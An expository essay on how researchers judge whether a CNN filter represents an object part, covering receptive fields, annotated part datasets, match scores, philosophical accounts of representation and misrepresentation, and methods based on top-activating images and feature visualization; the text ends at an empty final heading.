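# When does a convolutional filter represent an object part?

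## Filters, feature maps and object parts

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that analyses an image by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each convolutional layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, which are small sets of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final output, such as "horse" or "bus", mostly agrees with the labels on a large collection of images. No one specifies what any single filter should respond to, but researchers who inspect trained networks keep finding filters that seem to respond to a particular kind of thing. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to classify whole objects in which one filter detects bicycle wheels.

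Researchers who study how convolutional networks work often claim that a particular filter represents an object part, such as a wheel or a bird's head. These claims are hard to check. Several tests have been proposed, and a filter that passes one can fail another. Much of the disagreement comes from basic questions about what a filter computes, how much of the image affects its output, and where a head ends and a neck begins.

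### One layer, step by step

Suppose a five-by-five image shows a short vertical stripe, with 1 for each bright pixel and 0 for each dark one. The filter is a three-by-three grid of weights. We place it over the top left corner of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it, and add up the nine products. We then slide the filter one column to the right and repeat the calculation, continuing along each row until we have covered all nine positions where the filter fits.

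```
image          filter       nine sums     feature map
0 0 0 0 0      -1 0 1       1  0 -1       1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      -1 0 1       2  0 -2       2 0 0
0 0 1 0 0      -1 0 1       3  0 -3       3 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
```

The weights are negative on the left and positive on the right, so the sum is high where the image turns from dark to bright. The network then applies a nonlinearity, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The resulting grid is the filter's feature map for this image, and each number in it is an activation. The map keeps the layout of the image, so the 3 at the bottom left marks the left edge of the stripe, at the height where the stripe fills the filter from top to bottom.

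Real layers do the same thing on a larger scale. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image classification challenge in 2012, has five convolutional layers with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, and each filter in the fifth layer produces a feature map of 13 by 13 activations. A filter beyond the first layer has a separate grid of weights for each feature map that it takes as input, and it adds the results together. It therefore never touches the pixels directly. It combines the responses of earlier filters to simpler patterns, which is how a response to something as complicated as a head becomes possible at all. (Many papers write "unit" or "channel" where they mean a filter.)

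### From an activation back to the image

In the example, the activation of 3 depends on the nine pixels in rows three to five and columns one to three. These pixels are its receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it. A second layer could apply another three-by-three filter to the feature map. This filter fits in only one position, so it produces a single activation, which depends on all nine activations in the feature map and through them on all 25 pixels. The receptive field of this activation is therefore the whole image, even though the second filter is no bigger than the first.

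Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general rule. Start from one activation and work downwards. If a stretch of $r_l$ positions in the output of layer $l$ matters to that activation, then the stretch that matters one layer further down has the width

$$r_{l-1} = s_l \cdot r_l + (k_l - s_l),$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter and $s_l$ the stride, the number of positions that it moves at each step. With $k=3$ and $s=1$ in both layers, the width goes from 1 to 3 to 5, as in the example. Put one more layer underneath, with a filter of the same width and a stride of 2, and the 5 becomes $2 \cdot 5 + 1 = 11$. Strides multiply, so the receptive field grows quickly with depth. At the last layers it is 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50, two later and deeper networks. In the newest networks on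 the list that Araujo, Norris and Sim compiled, it usually covers the entire image.

Most object parts are much smaller than the receptive field of a filter in a deep layer. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) found that a receptive field in AlexNet's fifth layer covers most of the object. The field is also always square, while a part such as a leg is long and thin, and whatever activates the filter may lie well away from the field's centre. Tracing an activation back to the image therefore gives a region that contains its cause, but that region usually contains several parts.

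The full square exaggerates the problem, because its pixels do not all affect the activation equally. A central pixel can affect it along many paths through the layers, but a pixel at the edge has very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much an activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. The influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. In a network they trained to label street scenes, the theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but only a region about 150 pixels across had any appreciable influence.

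Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, got a similar answer with a different method. They took the images that activated a filter most, made about 5,000 copies of each with a small patch covering a different spot, and recorded how much the activation changed. At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, where the rule gives 195 pixels, the region that mattered was about 70 pixels wide on average, though this varied considerably between filters. This was measured on each filter's strongest responses, so weaker responses may depend on more or less of the image. Even 70 pixels is wide for an eye or an ear. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in their survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, add that one filter in a late layer may respond to both an animal's head and its tail, a problem that measuring width cannot solve.

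### What counts as a part

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues use "semantic part" to mean a region of an object that people can interpret, such as a wheel or a leg. In practice, it is a region with a name. Three other things are easy to confuse with a semantic part.

A landmark is a single point that marks a part, normally at its centre. It gives a beak's position but not its extent, so one can measure how far a filter's response is from the landmark but not how much the response overlaps the beak.

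A texture, such as fur or a grid pattern, has a characteristic look but no fixed place on the object. Zhang and Zhu describe a method that relies on this difference. It assumes that a filter that fires at many places in one image is more likely to be responding to a texture, a colour or an edge than to a part. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, though a bus has a row of windows, each of which is a part.

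The most troublesome case is the discriminative patch, a piece of the image that helps the network tell one class from another. Such a patch need not follow the outline of anything we have a name for. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found filters that respond to the bottom of a wheel, to a wing together with the tail, or to a strip where a part meets the background. The problem predates the popularity of CNNs. Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014) point out in *Detect What You Can* that many earlier object detectors learned whichever "parts" best separated the object from its background, and were often no use for finding the actual body parts. Zhou and colleagues make the point about faces. The mouth, eyes and nose are functional parts that have names, but the pieces that matter for recognition might be different, and there may be many ways to divide a face that work about equally well.

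An image patch can be both a semantic part and an excellent clue to the object's class, as a wheel is for a bicycle. But training rewards filters only for detecting useful clues, so whether a filter matches a named part has to be measured.

### The labels that serve as ground truth

Measurement needs images in which someone has already marked the parts. Three sets of labels recur in this research.

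Chen and colleagues made PASCAL-Part by adding a mask (an exact outline, filled in) for each object part to the images of an existing collection, PASCAL VOC 2010. The dataset's page, *pascal parts*, lists the parts for 20 object classes. A person has 24 parts, including a left and a right eyebrow, while boats, chairs, sofas and dining tables have only an outline of the whole object. Few researchers use the list as it stands. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues dropped distinctions such as left and right, merged the upper and lower arm, and removed parts that averaged 15 pixels or less or had hardly any examples, which left 105 parts in 16 classes. Eyebrows were among the parts they removed, so a filter that responded only to eyebrows could not count as an eyebrow filter when they scored filters against these labels.

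CUB-200-2011 contains only birds, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and labels their parts with landmarks. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) asked five paid online workers per image to mark 15 parts and say whether each was visible, then took the median of the five positions for each part. They measure error in units of the spread of the workers' clicks.

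Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets, is the broadest. It has 1,197 labelled visual categories, called concepts, which include whole objects, colours and textures. Of these, 234 are parts. The part labels come from PASCAL-Part and from ADE, a collection of annotated scenes, so results on Broden and PASCAL-Part are not fully independent. Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a meaning and ignored position words such as "left" and "front". A black pixel that PASCAL-Part assigns to the left front leg of a cat is therefore labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. A filter that responds to cats' legs but no other legs covers only a fraction of the pixels labelled "leg".

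*PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is a newer and coarser alternative, with about 24,000 images and only a handful of parts per class. A mammal's horns, for example, count as part of its head. The four sets of labels treat a bird as follows.

| Dataset | Form of the label | Division of a bird |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | Mask | Head, beak, neck, torso, tail; left and right eye, wing, leg and foot |
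| CUB-200-2011 | Point, with visibility | 15 points |
| Broden | Mask | As PASCAL-Part, without left and right |
| PartImageNet | Mask | Head, body, wing, foot, tail |

None of these divisions is the correct one. He et al. state that no clear rule can fix the boundary between head and body for all annotators and all poses. People who are free to choose their own words divide objects differently again. When Gonzalez-Garcia et al. asked two annotators to name whatever a filter responded to, the annotators often wrote "belly" or "back" for animals where PASCAL-Part has only "torso". For bottles, they named the base, the neck and the shoulder, all of which PASCAL-Part labels "body". Every list also has gaps. PASCAL-Part has no label for a car's door handle, so a filter that detected door handles perfectly would appear to match no part.

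### Scoring a match

A filter's response can be turned into a region of the image, for instance by keeping only the strongest activations. The standard measure of how well two regions match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If the filter's region has 25 pixels, the labelled head has 20, and they share 15, the union is $25 + 20 - 15 = 30$ and the IoU is $15/30 = 0.5$.

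IoU falls when a region is too large as well as when it misses its target. A square of 100 pixels that contains all of that 20-pixel head scores only 0.2, so receptive field size matters a lot in practice. IoU also falls when the filter and the annotations divide the object into different parts. Chen and colleagues count a part as detected when the IoU is at least 0.4, a threshold that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues adopted. If the belly makes up a third of the torso, a filter that picks out the belly perfectly has an IoU of 0.33 with "torso", which is below that threshold.

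With a threshold in place, each response is either a hit or a false alarm, and one can count over many images. Precision is the share of the filter's responses that fall on the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's instances to which the filter responds. Say that a set of images contains four heads and a filter gives five responses, here in order from the strongest to the weakest:

| Rank | Falls on | Precision so far | Recall so far |
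|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Head | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 3 | Tail | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 | Head | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | Grass | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Precision and recall both depend on how many responses are counted. After two responses, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5; after five, they are 0.6 and 0.75. Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose a cutoff by summarising precision over all levels of recall. Its simplest form averages one value per head, which is the precision at the point where the filter finds that head, or zero if it never does: $(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 \approx 0.69$. A high AP requires a filter to find most of the heads and to rank them above everything else.

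Someone who looked only at this filter's two strongest responses would call it a head filter, but looking at all five would also reveal a tail, a patch of grass and a head that the filter missed. The responses also don't show whether the network uses the filter to classify the picture as a bird. So what must be true of a filter for it to represent the head?

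## What the word "represents" claims

"This filter represents wheels" combines at least five claims. The first is that the filter responds to wheels, and the second is that it responds to little else. The third is that it responds to wheels across images, whether they belong to a lorry or a pram. The fourth is that someone who saw only this filter's feature map could say where the wheels are. The fifth is that the network uses the filter's response as evidence of objects with wheels, so the score for "car" or "bicycle" goes up when the filter fires.

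Neuroscientists make similar claims about brain cells and have a similar list of criteria. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) gives four. A neural response is sensitive to a feature if it changes when the feature changes. It is specific to that feature rather than a second one if it still changes with the first while the second stays constant. It is invariant to the second feature if it does not change when that feature does, and it is functional if it causes behaviour. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) uses the same four headings and likewise distinguishes functionality from the other three by what the response causes downstream.

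Specificity in the 2022 definition guards against confounds. Wheels in photographs nearly always stand on tarmac, so a filter that responds to tarmac will be more active in pictures with wheels than in those without. It will look sensitive to wheels until someone tests it on a picture of an empty road. Specificity in this sense differs from responding to little else, which is closer to invariance. None of the four criteria tests whether one cell, or one filter, is enough by itself.

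Some of the five claims can easily be true of a filter while others are false. The table shows six hypothetical filters in a late layer of a network that sorts photographs into classes such as "car", "boat" and "kitchen". "Ignored" means that the next layer gives the filter's output a weight of zero.

| Filter | Responds to wheels | To little else | Across images | Enough by itself | Raises vehicle scores |
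|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on some wheels, some leaves and some faces; ignored | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fires on the wheels of one model of tractor and on nothing else; ignored | Hardly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fires on every wheel and every dinner plate; ignored | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stays at zero on wheels and fires everywhere else; ignored | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fires on tarmac | No | No | No | No | Yes |
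| Fires on every wheel and on nothing else; ignored | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Consistency is the only claim that can't be true by itself, because a filter that responds to wheels in many images must respond to wheels. The unusual filter that stays at zero on wheels would let anyone who knew the rule locate every wheel from its feature map, though a researcher who looked only at strong activations would miss this.

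Whether a filter is enough by itself also matters when the network does use it. Suppose filter A gives 5 on wheels and 5 on plates, filter B gives 0 on wheels and 5 on plates, and both give 0 on everything else. Neither filter alone picks out wheels. But the next layer can subtract B from A, which gives 5 on wheels and 0 on plates and everything else. This weighted combination of filters, called a direction, is a perfect wheel detector. Someone who tested only A might wrongly conclude that the network cannot distinguish wheels from plates.

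The yes and no entries in the table are a simplification. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* points out that its criteria come in degrees, and the same is true for filters. A filter might respond to 80 per cent of wheels, with a third of its responses being to other things. Anyone who says it represents wheels has to decide how much of each property is enough.

### Coactivation and functional role

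Researchers often don't say which of these claims they are making. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, complains of this vagueness and proposes a definition. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

1. **Coactivation:** the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept.
2. **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role of the concept in the prediction.

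His simplest example is Newton's law of gravity, where the variable *m* represents mass because a larger mass gives a stronger predicted pull. A part of a network would represent addition if it were active whenever the network added and the network could no longer add without it.

Coactivation covers whether a filter responds to the part and, if the instances are varied enough, whether it does so across images. Functional role covers whether the network uses that response. As worded, neither condition rules out a filter that also responds to other things. Filter A, which fires on wheels and plates, could meet both conditions for wheels and also for plates. Freiesleben says that having a concept involves judging which objects it applies to and which it doesn't, so he presumably wants selectivity as well, but a test built on his definition would have to add that requirement.

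He also separates two questions that people tend to treat as one: whether networks learn human concepts, and whether they store them in single units. He finds mixed evidence on the first question. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, which would hardly work if the network had learned only the quirks of one dataset. But noise too faint for a person to see can make a network label a panda as a gibbon, so networks must also rely on patterns that people don't use.

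Freiesleben is much more sceptical that single units store concepts. Researchers can synthesise an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, but the result depends on the starting image and the random seed, and the images for one unit appeared to show cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Network Dissection, which compares a unit's response with labelled regions, counts a very small overlap as a match. Removing the matched units usually does little harm to the network's performance. Networks don't seem to need selective units, since training that discourages units from specialising in one class can improve performance. Freiesleben says he would change his mind if a network's units coactivated with human concepts and removing those units destroyed the concepts' role in the prediction.

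The argument from removal is weaker than the rest. Suppose a network has two identical wheel filters, and either one gives the next layer enough signal to recognise a car. Removing one changes nothing, so neither filter passes the test of functional role, although the pair does. Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units in one network matched the concept "airplane", and he infers from the small effect of removing units that losing all 37 would probably do little harm. He cites no experiment that removed all of them. Other units can compensate for one missing duplicate, but they may not be able to compensate for the whole set. If removing a filter has little effect, the network can work without it, but the filter may still represent something.

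Freiesleben counts the philosopher Tim Räz among those who find the evidence for single units compelling, but Räz (2023) is more guarded in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. He writes that networks spread concepts over many neurons, and even over several layers, and he calls existing detection methods unreliable. Räz treats having a concept as a set of abilities, and he distinguishes a concept's extension (the things that fall under it) from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has four legs, a head and fur. A network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars seems to have learned "airplane" without anyone labelling airplanes for it, and to use the concept for both classes. Räz is more optimistic about such cases, which he takes as evidence that networks learn relations between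 concepts, not just lists of instances.

Räz and Freiesleben can therefore both be right about the same network. In the example of filters A and B, the network has learned to tell wheels from other things and can use that ability for cars, buses and bicycles, as Räz would expect, but no single filter stands for wheels, as Freiesleben would expect. They disagree more about the standard of proof. Räz hopes for several imperfect methods that agree, while Freiesleben asks for an intervention on the unit itself.

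### Standing for a part and standing in for a concept

Some of the dispute may come from the word "represents". Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that talk of representations in deep learning mixes up a functional and a relational conception. Roughly, a representation in the functional sense does a certain job inside a system, while one in the relational sense stands for something outside it, as a map stands for a city. Duede accepts that a deep learning model represents its target in the relational sense. But the parts of a map also stand for parts of the city, as a blue line stands for a river, and he argues that in general there is no good reason to believe that the parts of a network do the same. On his view, a network's capacity to represent is largely global and does not break down into stable local parts.

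If Duede is right, a filter can be useful for recognising cars without representing wheels, and its usefulness is not evidence that it represents them. His claim is about networks in general, so finding one filter that does represent wheels would not refute it. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, doubts even the concession about whole models. He argues that when researchers apply a generic architecture with few constraints from theory, the result falls short of scientific representation, partly because no one does the interpretive work that normally connects a model to its target. He thinks theoretically motivated constraints can make up for this.

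*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes what networks learn more modestly, as proxies for concepts. A proxy fills the same roles as the thing it replaces in some contexts, but not in all of them. A colleague can vote on your behalf in a meeting without taking over the rest of your job. For Boge, the roles that matter are causal. Something in a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it has all the causal effects in those tasks that a concept would have in a person's reasoning, and lacks them in some task outside the set. The definition is deliberately generous. Boge thinks an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person". An engineer put that proxy there, whereas deep networks develop theirs in training.

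Boge's main evidence comes from a network that generates images. Switching off the units associated with trees made trees disappear from the pictures, so those units had a causal role. The same network had units that produced artefacts, such as greyish-violet smudges, and the researchers removed the artefacts by switching those units off. A person who learned what a bedroom is would never treat smudges as something that goes with beds. Boge concludes that the network had picked up correlations between patterns of pixels and had no concept of a bed. He concedes that a defender could credit the network with a concept of greyish-violet smudges, but thinks this would stretch the word "concept" too far.

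One bad association is weak evidence that a network has no concepts at all, since people have odd associations too. For filters, the more useful part of Boge's account is its relativity to tasks. We can test whether a filter is a proxy for wheels when the network classifies ordinary photographs of vehicles, and a positive result implies nothing about images of cartoons or car crashes.

### Wheel, circle or dark round shape?

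Even if a filter does well on all five claims, "wheel" may be the wrong word for what it detects. Suppose the filter fires on the wheels in thousands of photographs and on almost nothing else, and the network stops recognising cars without it. The wheels in those photographs are also round, mostly dark and close to the ground. If the photographs contain few other round things, a filter for circles would give the same results, as would a filter for dark round shapes near the ground.

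In Räz's example, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an airplane. He connects this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that the evidence always leaves open what a word refers to. Räz adds that an incomplete list of labels makes the problem worse, because a method that picks the best match will choose a label even when the right one is missing. PASCAL-Part has no label for "circle", so comparing a filter with its labels can identify it as a wheel detector but not as a circle detector.

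Freiesleben describes the same problem for methods that define a concept by example images. If the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the method may find "orange" rather than "basketball".

More photographs of the same kind will not help. The images that can decide are those in which the candidate descriptions make different predictions:

| Test image | If it detects wheels | If it detects circles | If it detects dark round shapes near the ground |
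|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car from the side | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| White plate on a table | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Black ball on a pavement | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Overturned car, wheels in the air | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| Wheel seen edge-on, as an upright rectangle | Fires | Silent | Silent |

Neuroscientists test specificity by varying one feature while holding the others fixed. Ordinary image collections contain few overturned cars, which is one reason to favour Räz's suggestion of using synthetic data. With rendered images, a researcher could recolour a wheel, lift it off the ground or turn it edge-on, one change at a time.

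The choice would be less clear than the table makes it look. A filter that doesn't respond to the overturned car might detect dark shapes near the ground, or it might detect wheels but fail on a kind of picture that rarely occurred in training. Other descriptions always apply to the same images, so no photograph can separate them. For example, whatever looks like a wheel also looks like the round thing that a vehicle rolls on.

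### Has the filter made a mistake?

Suppose a filter that fires on wheels also fires on a plate. We could say that the filter represents wheels and this activation is an error, or that it never represented wheels, as its response to the plate shows. The activation is the same under both readings, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpreting neural networks, illustrates it with a neural state that fires for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also for an impersonator. Because the state correlates with both, a theory based only on correlation has to say that it means "Halle Berry or Halle Berry impersonator", not that it mistakes the impersonator for Berry. By the same reasoning, the filter means "wheel or plate", and if it later fires on a clock, its meaning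 will expand to include clocks, so it can never be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) says that a representation can be false, whereas information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire, is always true. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) agrees that a state may carry a lot of information about something without representing it.

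We therefore need a standard other than the filter's own responses to call its response to a plate a mistake. The task might provide one. *Use and usability* (2026) discusses a brain area that responds to faces and to objects that look like faces. The information alone gives no reason to call the second response an error, but it becomes one once we assume that faces matter more to the organism than face-like objects do. Similarly, a response to a plate is an error in a network that only sorts vehicles, because plates are no use for that task. The same response from the same filter could be useful if the network must also recognise kitchens.

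A filter's history might also determine what it represents. Teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, explains what something represents by its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that these theories usually take an item's function to be what natural selection, "or some other similar process", selected it for. Training a network looks like such a process, and Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* reports some success applying the theory to artificial networks. On this account, training shaped the filter's weights because responding to wheels reduced the network's errors. Responding to plates did not help reduce them, so it counts as a malfunction.

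But on the training photographs, responding to dark round shapes near the ground reduced the errors just as well. Teleosemantics has the same problem with animals. A frog snaps at flies and at any small dark dot that moves like one, so its history leaves open whether the state that causes the snap means "fly", "food" or "black dot". Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that none of the existing accounts solves this, and proposes to determine content by what best explains the function. We can use a filter's training history to rule out plates, at least if they played no part in training, but it is harder to use it to choose between descriptions that were true of the same training images.

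Downstream use is the easiest candidate for an experimenter to test. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that a theory of representation must explain how a state gets one determinate content, and points to the other components that use that state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that receives two pairs of items and has to judge whether the pairs agree, meaning that the items are alike in both pairs or different in both. One internal state has the function of tracking whether the items in the second pair are alike. When that state takes the value for "alike" although the items differ, the network gives the wrong answer, and it seems natural to say that the state misrepresents the pair and that this helps explain the error.

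Suppose a filter that responds to wheels also fires on a plate in a photograph of a kitchen. If the later layers raise the score for "car", as they do for a wheel, and the network outputs "car", calling the response a mistake explains the output. If the later layers instead combine the filter with another one that fires on cutlery, and raise the score for "kitchen", the response isn't a mistake. It indicates something round, and the later layers determine what the object is. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by changing the filter's activation at the plate and measuring which score changes.

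Some philosophers would define representation without including the possibility of mistakes. Harding's 2023 criteria for language models tie representation to a particular task and include the possibility of misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that criteria for diagnosing representation don't need to include misrepresentation, and that tying the verdict to a task makes it less general. Boge questions whether the patterns a network learns have content at all. A representation with content specifies a way the world might be but perhaps isn't, and in Boge's view the learned patterns have no such condition to meet, beyond training ending near a minimum of the loss, its measure of error. If so, the filter that fires on a plate has not made a mistake, because no condition determines when its response would be correct.

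Even if we accept the standard of use, it can distinguish between two descriptions of a filter only when the network's task does. A network that sorts cars from boats draws the same conclusion from a wheel as from a dark round shape near the ground, so its use of the filter favours neither description. Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, suggests accepting this. He compares indeterminate content to vagueness. The word "bald" is usable even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Similarly, a filter's content may be indeterminate between "wheel" and "dark round shape near the ground", but "sail" is still clearly a wrong description.

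## Judging a filter by the images that activate it most

The oldest way to decide what a filter represents is to run many images through the network, pick out the few that activate the filter most, and see what they have in common. If they all show heads, the researcher calls it a head filter. This method requires no labelled parts, so it can find things that the usual lists of part labels leave out, such as door handles. But the researcher sees only a tiny sample of the filter's responses and has to judge by eye what the images share.

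### Patches and projections

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took a random selection of filters from a network much like AlexNet and showed the nine image patches that activated each one most. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, and some in the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had filters for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had filters for whole objects, such as keyboards.

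The image patch for a filter in a deep layer contains much more than whatever caused the activation, so Zeiler and Fergus also projected each activation back to the pixels. They set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. The network's pooling step had kept only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, and they returned that value to its original position, which they had recorded during the forward pass. They then replaced negative values with zero, applied the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally, and repeated these steps layer by layer down to the image. The result resembles a piece of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most stand out. For one filter in the fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass behind the objects.

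To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a few test images. The activity in a feature map dropped sharply when the square covered the region that the projection had picked out. They also recorded how the square changed the network's output, and the region that most affected the output was not always the one that most affected the feature map. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel disrupted the classification most.

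They used masking again to test whether the network responds similarly to the same part in different images. In five photographs of dogs, they covered a part of the face, such as the left eye, and recorded which activations in the fifth layer rose and which fell. The pattern of changes differed less between photographs when they covered the same part (scores of 0.067 to 0.079, where lower means closer agreement) than when they covered random regions (0.107). This is some evidence that the layer as a whole responds consistently to a part, but it doesn't identify any one filter as the eye filter.

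Showing patches rather than whole photographs still matters in newer networks such as vision transformers, which divide an image into patches at the start. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) finds that many features in their early layers respond to only a few patches, sometimes just one. The whole photograph then gives little idea of what the feature responds to.

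### Asking people who did not build the method

The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects that interpreting such pictures is subjective and is typically done by the method's inventors. Zhou and colleagues had already partly addressed this by having workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, describe each filter in their own words.

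To remove the irrelevant parts of each image, Zhou and colleagues first measured each filter's receptive field. They covered small patches of the image, 11 pixels wide and three pixels apart, and recorded how the filter's activation changed. The changes formed a map of the spots that mattered in that image. They centred each map on the filter's strongest activation, then averaged the maps over the images that activated the filter most. They used the resulting receptive field to cut out the region behind each response.

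A worker saw the 60 cut-out images that activated a filter most and had to do three things:

1. Name the theme that the images shared.
2. Mark the images that didn't fit it.
3. Say whether the theme was a simple element or colour, a texture or material, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene.

Three images with strongly negative scores served as a check, and workers had to mark all three as misfits before they could submit their answers. The filter's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. About 60 per cent of the filters in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent.

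Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained to classify objects and the other to classify scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries. The object network had more filters for object parts, especially around the fourth convolutional layer, while the scene network had more for whole objects. In the object network's last convolutional layer, 15 of the 256 filters responded to dogs, and several more responded to parts of dogs, such as legs and bodies.

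These labels are better evidence than a researcher's own impression, but the threshold is lenient. A filter can pass even if 14 of the 60 images that activate it most don't fit the theme. The same worker also names the theme and judges which images fit it, which favors vague themes, because "animal" will fit more images than "dog's leg".

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why this matters with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit responds only to the first three. The right label is "pet", but "animal" also fits every image that activates the unit, so both labels get a perfect score. (The paper calls this score recall because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. This report calls it precision.) Only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo can rule out "animal", and someone who looks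 only at the top images never sees them.

Zhou and colleagues, for example, found six filters in the scene network that responded to lamps, each to a different type. The label "lamp" fits the top images of all six, though each filter fails to respond to many lamps.

### Images made to activate a filter

Another drawback of photographs is that they show several things at once, and any of them could be what activates the filter. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a feather filter. The photographs that most activate it will probably show birds, so they also contain beaks, claws and blue sky. Feature visualization tries to avoid this problem by creating an image from scratch that contains only what activates the filter.

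The procedure starts with random noise. The computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the filter's activation, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a(x_t)$ is the filter's activation averaged over its feature map, $\nabla_x a$ is the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Zimmermann and colleagues ran at least 2,500 steps for each set of images.

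Optimising an image to activate a filter, without further constraints, tends to produce noisy patterns that activate it strongly but mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore randomly shift and rotate the image during optimisation, or add terms to the objective that favour natural-looking images. They also often generate several images for the same filter and add a term that favours differences between them, in case the filter responds to several unrelated things.

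It's then hard to know how much of the picture comes from the filter. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce their own biases. The starting noise also affects the picture. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain activity, and makes several images for a brain area that responds to faces. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends looking at all the images and choosing a representative one. That seems to me a risky way to find out what a unit does, because someone who expects a face will choose the image that looks most like one.

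### Can people predict a filter's responses?

If top images reveal what a filter responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Participants saw nine images that activated a filter strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to choose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct. The example images were either photographs or feature visualizations:

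| Experiment | Examples shown | Correct with visualizations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 participants | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 participants | One strong | 65% | 73% |

Participants were more accurate, more confident and almost four seconds faster with photographs than with visualizations, although Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline for the visualizations to beat. Experts did no better than lay people, and filters that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

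Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale to see whether bigger and better networks have filters that are easier to understand. They compared nine networks, seven of them convolutional. The largest had 89 million weights, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8 million, and some had trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. They drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 Mechanical Turk workers judged each unit. When the examples were photographs, workers chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Workers did better with photographs than with visualizations in every network tested with both.

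These scores show that top images usually share something people can detect, but not that it is an object part, because participants never have to name anything. Zimmermann and colleagues deliberately asked only which set of examples a photograph fitted better, so a filter for grass could score as well as a filter for heads. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the easy filters tended to have clear object parts or shapes in their images, but say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

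### Visualizations that mislead

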